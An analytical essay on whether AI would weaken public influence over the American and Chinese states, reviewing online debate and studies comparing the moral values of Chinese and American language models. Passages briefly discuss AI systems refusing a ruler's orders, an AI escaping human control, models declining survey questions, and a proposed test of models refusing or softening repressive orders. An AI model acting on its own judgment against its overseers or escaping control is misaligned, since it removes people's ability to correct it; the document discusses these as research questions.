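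If each person in a hypothetical plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the plot stays secret 13% of the time when it needs 100 people (0.98 to the power of 100) and 90% of the time when it needs five. The same arithmetic applies to a president's staff or a general's headquarters, in both the United States and China.

AI systems could also refuse orders. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argued that systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. That could make them a better safeguard than soldiers, who may obey because they are afraid or need their pay. But a ruler who controls an AI system's training may be able to remove its objections much more easily than a general's.

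### If leaders count for more

A simple formula shows what a weaker public would mean for forecasts based on surveys. Let w be the public's share of influence over what a state does, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the leaders' values account for the rest. Then

predicted difference between two states = w × difference between publics + (1 − w) × difference between leaders.

Asked to choose between freedom and security, 71% of Americans and 7% of Chinese chose freedom, a gap of 64 percentage points. If w, the weight of public values in predicting a state's conduct, is 0.5, the publics contribute 32 points to the predicted difference between the two states. If AI reduces w to 0.1, they contribute 6.4 points. These contributions are illustrative, not estimates, because nobody has measured w and a state's conduct isn't on the same scale as a survey answer.

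The total also depends on the leaders. In the table, a positive number means that the American state or its leaders favour freedom more.

| Difference between leaders | Predicted difference if w = 0.5 | Predicted difference if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 points, as large as between publics | 64 | 64 |
| 32 points | 48 | 35.2 |
| None | 32 | 6.4 |
| −32 points, in the opposite direction | 16 | −22.4 |

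If leaders fully share their publics' values, a fall in w changes nothing, and surveys of citizens remain a good guide. Leaders grow up in the same societies as their citizens, so some of the difference between publics probably carries over to them. But a small group of leaders can hold values far from their country's average, and when w is low, there is less to offset an unusual ruler's values. The last row shows how the forecast could get the direction of the difference wrong.

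If the public's influence, w, falls, the two states may also become more alike because the freer one becomes less free. Suppose leaders in both countries score 30% on the same scale, an invented figure. Reducing w from 0.5 to 0.1 would then lower the American state's score from 50.5% to 34.1% and raise the Chinese state's from 18.5% to 27.7%. The American decline accounts for nearly two-thirds of the convergence. A loss of public influence would do the most harm where people want more freedom than their leaders do.

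The formula uses the same w for both countries and every subject, which is unrealistic. Publics already have more influence over local services than over wars, and AI might reduce their influence over policing while leaving them in control of school meals.

### What might preserve the public's influence

Elections don't require voters to be economically useful. Politicians in rich democracies court retired people because they vote, even though most of them neither work nor serve in the army. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that the remedies for disempowerment will be political, because people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and the state can tax the gains from automation and redistribute them.

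Retired people, though, have working relatives and live under a system that still needs most adults. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until neither politicians nor voters understood the results well enough to object. Courts could also stay open while the government ignored their rulings, if it no longer needed human officials to carry out its orders.

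How fast states automate their work may matter as much as whether they do. If AI replaces tax officials over 20 years, voters will have several elections to set limits while the state still needs them. A country that automates its army and administration within one presidential term would have at most one or two elections to do so.

AI could also help leaders learn what people want, which elected politicians and dictators both often misjudge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes AI systems that would represent individual people in public deliberations, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually in state and federal lawmaking. That could narrow the gap between what people want and what becomes law. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) gives a more cautious account, in which AI agents that draft proposals and run campaigns could strengthen citizens' groups or increase the influence of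 elites, depending on who has them. If a company can run a million agents and a residents' association can run ten, officials may hear mostly from the company.

Better information raises w only if leaders have a reason to use it. A ruler who learns from monitored messages that most people hate a policy could change the policy or arrest the people most likely to organise against it. A county official who knew from AI surveillance that no protest was coming might not bother to answer letters.

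Some people hope that a secure regime would have less reason to be cruel. OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* suggests that if everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, it might tolerate speech that it now treats as a threat, and small drones could stop violent rebels without harming them. The piece also gives two objections. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly in power, and speech that can't change anything is worth less. China's history is mixed. The party represses most people far less than it did under Mao Zedong, but it became stricter again under Xi Jinping, when its surveillance was better than ever.

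Great wealth is another reason for some optimism. If AI made an economy 100 times larger, giving citizens as much as the whole country produces today would take 1% of output. A ruler who cared even slightly about the public might pay that. But this only helps with things money can buy, and giving people the power to remove him would still be a large sacrifice for a ruler.

### The debate over American and Chinese leadership

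Much of the online argument about which country should lead in AI does not address these questions. In April 2025 Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked on LessWrong why so many people assume that AGI under the CCP would be worse than AGI under the US government. OscarD's essay answers that an American lead would be better. A June 2026 LessWrong post argued that the CCP guards its power so closely that it might restrain dangerous AI sooner than the US would. Its author still leaned toward the United States on some points but ended up much more ambivalent.

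Few of the arguments rely directly on what ordinary people value. In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, the user robo predicted that 100 random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would put more weight on political self-determination, and less on unity, than 100 random Chinese people. The WVS answers on freedom and security make this plausible. But David J Higgs pointed out that neither country would choose its authors at random. The people involved would be security officials, company staff and politicians, whose values differ from the average person's.

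OscarD's argument that moral progress has mostly begun in the West is about philosophers, campaigners and the freedom to listen to them rather than public values, since Chinese and American attitudes to farmed animals differ little. China came last of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of national income against 1.44% in the United States, but OscarD gives this little weight because the two societies are so different. One commenter explained that people in China expect families and the government to do much of what charities do in the West.

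Other arguments concern leaders' values, with some favoring China and others the United States. A user called sammyboiz expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more equally, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and has built a severe police state in Xinjiang. Wagner was more impressed by the stated ideals of some American AI executives, though he admitted these could be a pose. Ben, another commenter, worried that Americans tend to regard their values as universal truths. An American AI might then want to remake every other society, while a Chinese one might leave foreigners alone if they posed no threat. This is a reason to distinguish how much a government values freedom at home from how much it wants to rule abroad.

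The most convincing arguments for American leadership concern institutions. In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, Erich Grunewald noted that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits could influence a government AI project or expose an attempt to concentrate power. Wagner added that elections would give the country several chances to change course before anything became permanent. OscarD argues that the system the CCP imposed is more to blame than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture but is far more liberal and pluralistic. Taiwanese survey answers, which combine concern for security with support for democracy, fit this view. But Taiwan is only one case, and a small island under American protection may not show how a democratic China would behave as a great power.

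These institutions help only if they survive. Under the same post, sanyer thought that whoever controlled a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and the legislature. Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, doubted that the Western model of government would survive AGI, wherever it was first developed. If they are right, American institutions would be weakest when OscarD and Grunewald are counting on them most. OscarD told one commenter that people who are no longer economically useful would need political power to protect their interests, and could more easily imagine China neglecting them than the United States doing so.

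Self-interest alone might make the CCP cautious, because a superintelligent AI that escaped human control would threaten its hold on power. The June 2026 post pointed out that China was refusing to buy some advanced American chips after the United States had lifted its ban on them, and was publicising court rulings that protected workers whom AI had replaced. Both suggest that the Chinese government puts some goals ahead of developing AI quickly. But refusing the chips also helps China build its own chip industry, which it may need to compete later.

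GeneSmith, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, made the good point that the Soviet leadership also cared about staying in power, yet ran a reckless biological weapons programme because it was competing with the United States. Anthrax leaked from one of its plants in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The June post acknowledged that officials in authoritarian states may also hide bad news from their superiors. An American engineer could warn the public about a dangerous system, but a Chinese engineer would have to rely on superiors being willing to listen.

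| Argument | Favours | Relies mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Random Americans would write a freer constitution for AI | United States | Public values |
| Most recent moral progress began in the West | United States | Elite values and institutions |
| The CCP would share wealth more equally | China | Elite values |
| Voters, courts and journalists would limit abuses | United States | Institutions |
| Taiwan shows that the system matters more than culture | United States | Institutions |
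| A party afraid of losing power would restrain AI sooner | China | Leaders' self-interest and institutions |

Only one of these arguments depends mainly on public values, so better surveys would settle little of the dispute. Both sides would learn more from evidence on how well courts and legislatures can supervise a government's AI systems.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes another assumption in the debate, that one country could gain a decisive lead. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors copy each advance, and it notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2–3 months, down from 12–14 months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed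 models. But in October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

A lead of a few months could still become decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because the leader would make more progress in that time. If neither the United States nor China pulls ahead, their rivalry would limit what each can do abroad, which might protect foreigners. But it would also keep pressure on both to automate their armies and economies, so it wouldn't necessarily protect their own citizens' influence.

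### Values in Chinese and American models

If AI systems do much of a state's work, their tendencies could affect how the state treats people. An AI clerk that applies a vague rule thousands of times a day would have some of the discretion that human officials have. One might expect Chinese models to behave more like Chinese people and American models more like Americans.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie, and ten American models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models answered two sets of questions. One was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The other was 19 World Values Survey questions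 about whether actions such as divorce, abortion or terrorism are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. They repeated this after telling the model it was from China, and again after telling it it was from the United States. They compared the models' average answers with those of 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans on the moral foundations questions, and with those of 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans on the WVS questions.

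The similarity score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that a model and a person rank the items in the same order and with the same relative gaps, and 0 means that their answers are unrelated. Haslett and colleagues first adjusted each set of answers to average zero, which removes any general tendency to rate high or low and makes the score equal to an ordinary correlation.

All 20 models answered the moral foundations questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Every model that answered all the World Values Survey (WVS) questions also answered those more like Americans. On the WVS questions, the models' average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was slightly smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American ones (roughly 0.315). On the moral foundations questions, the gap was about 0.175, and the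 models' country of origin made no clear difference.

On World Values Survey questions, prompting the model in the human respondents' language and giving it their nationality each raised the similarity between its answers and theirs by only about 0.04. A Chinese citizen who asks a model in Chinese for moral advice may therefore still get answers closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

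A few topics account for much of the pattern. Americans and the models rated care for others very highly, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. Leaving out the care statements reduced the gap on the moral foundations by about a third (0.056 of 0.175). On the WVS questions, Americans and the models found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than Chinese respondents did, and beating children and wrongly claiming government benefits harder to justify.

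Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because the companies don't publish their training data. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Companies also train models to be harmless, which would raise the models' ratings for care.

The study has important gaps. Five models refused to answer some WVS questions, such as the one on abortion, so the main WVS result comes from only 15 models. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, which suggests that the questionnaire doesn't separate the two publics well. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

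The 19 WVS questions are also mostly about private conduct, and none covers the choice between freedom and security or obedience to a government. A Chinese model can give tolerant answers about divorce and still decline to discuss the killings in Beijing in 1989. That kind of obedience matters more to the CCP than liberal opinions about sex, and it would matter more to people living under an AI-empowered state.

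### From answers to actions

Later studies also find that Chinese and American models resemble each other. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions, which expressed different values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, such as security, achievement and universalism. The researchers counted how often five American and five Chinese models chose actions expressing each value. The frequencies were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair of models.

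The questions may explain part of this agreement. The average profile of 47 American participants also correlated at 0.99 with the models' profiles, so some kinds of action may have been better advice whatever the adviser's values. Individual participants looked far more varied, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that variety is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points on how often they chose any one value.

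The models also completed a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Their answers correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in the scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on ten values. Still, a model's description of its values seems to be a poor guide even to its choices in multiple-choice scenarios.

Other tests have had similar results. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen et al., 2025) compared models' measured values with their ratings of actions in everyday situations, such as whether to take in elderly parents or find them a care home. The correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and some were negative, according to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026). *GYROval* also cites a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

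One reason may be that models tend strongly to agree with statements. In a test described by Didenko and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models pairs of scales with opposite wording. People's scores on such pairs are negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' scores were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Haslett and colleagues' adjustment removes the general part of this tendency, but it can't show that what remains would guide a model's actions.

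Didenko and colleagues tried to get closer to behaviour by giving 224 short scenarios to 20 models, including American, Chinese and Russian ones. Each offered two reasonable options, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. In some scenarios the model was an adviser, while in others it judged someone's behaviour, chose on a person's behalf or acted as an agent. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same across roles, topics, languages and settings, but their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. Some models were over five times as sensitive to their role as others, so a model that sounds liberal as an adviser may act differently as an official.

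The scores may be biased. The researchers could automatically identify the option that counted toward a higher score in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. The order never changed in the main test, so a model that tends to pick the second option would get a high score whatever its values.

None of these experiments put a model in charge of anything for long. A better test would have Chinese and American models run an imaginary government office for several simulated weeks, where they could access citizens' records and would receive steadily more repressive orders. Researchers could record which orders each model carried out, softened, reported or refused. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values in a model's reasoning with those in the dialogue it then writes, and researchers could use the same method to see whether a model's stated objections affect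 what it does.

Even a model with firm values might not keep them once a government took control of it. Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to choose the action that best fitted it, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Telling them to act as a person who held that value reduced their accuracy by only a few points. A state that could retrain its models or change their instructions could probably get much of the behaviour it wanted. The values that developers gave a model would therefore protect the public only while somebody could stop the government from replacing those values.
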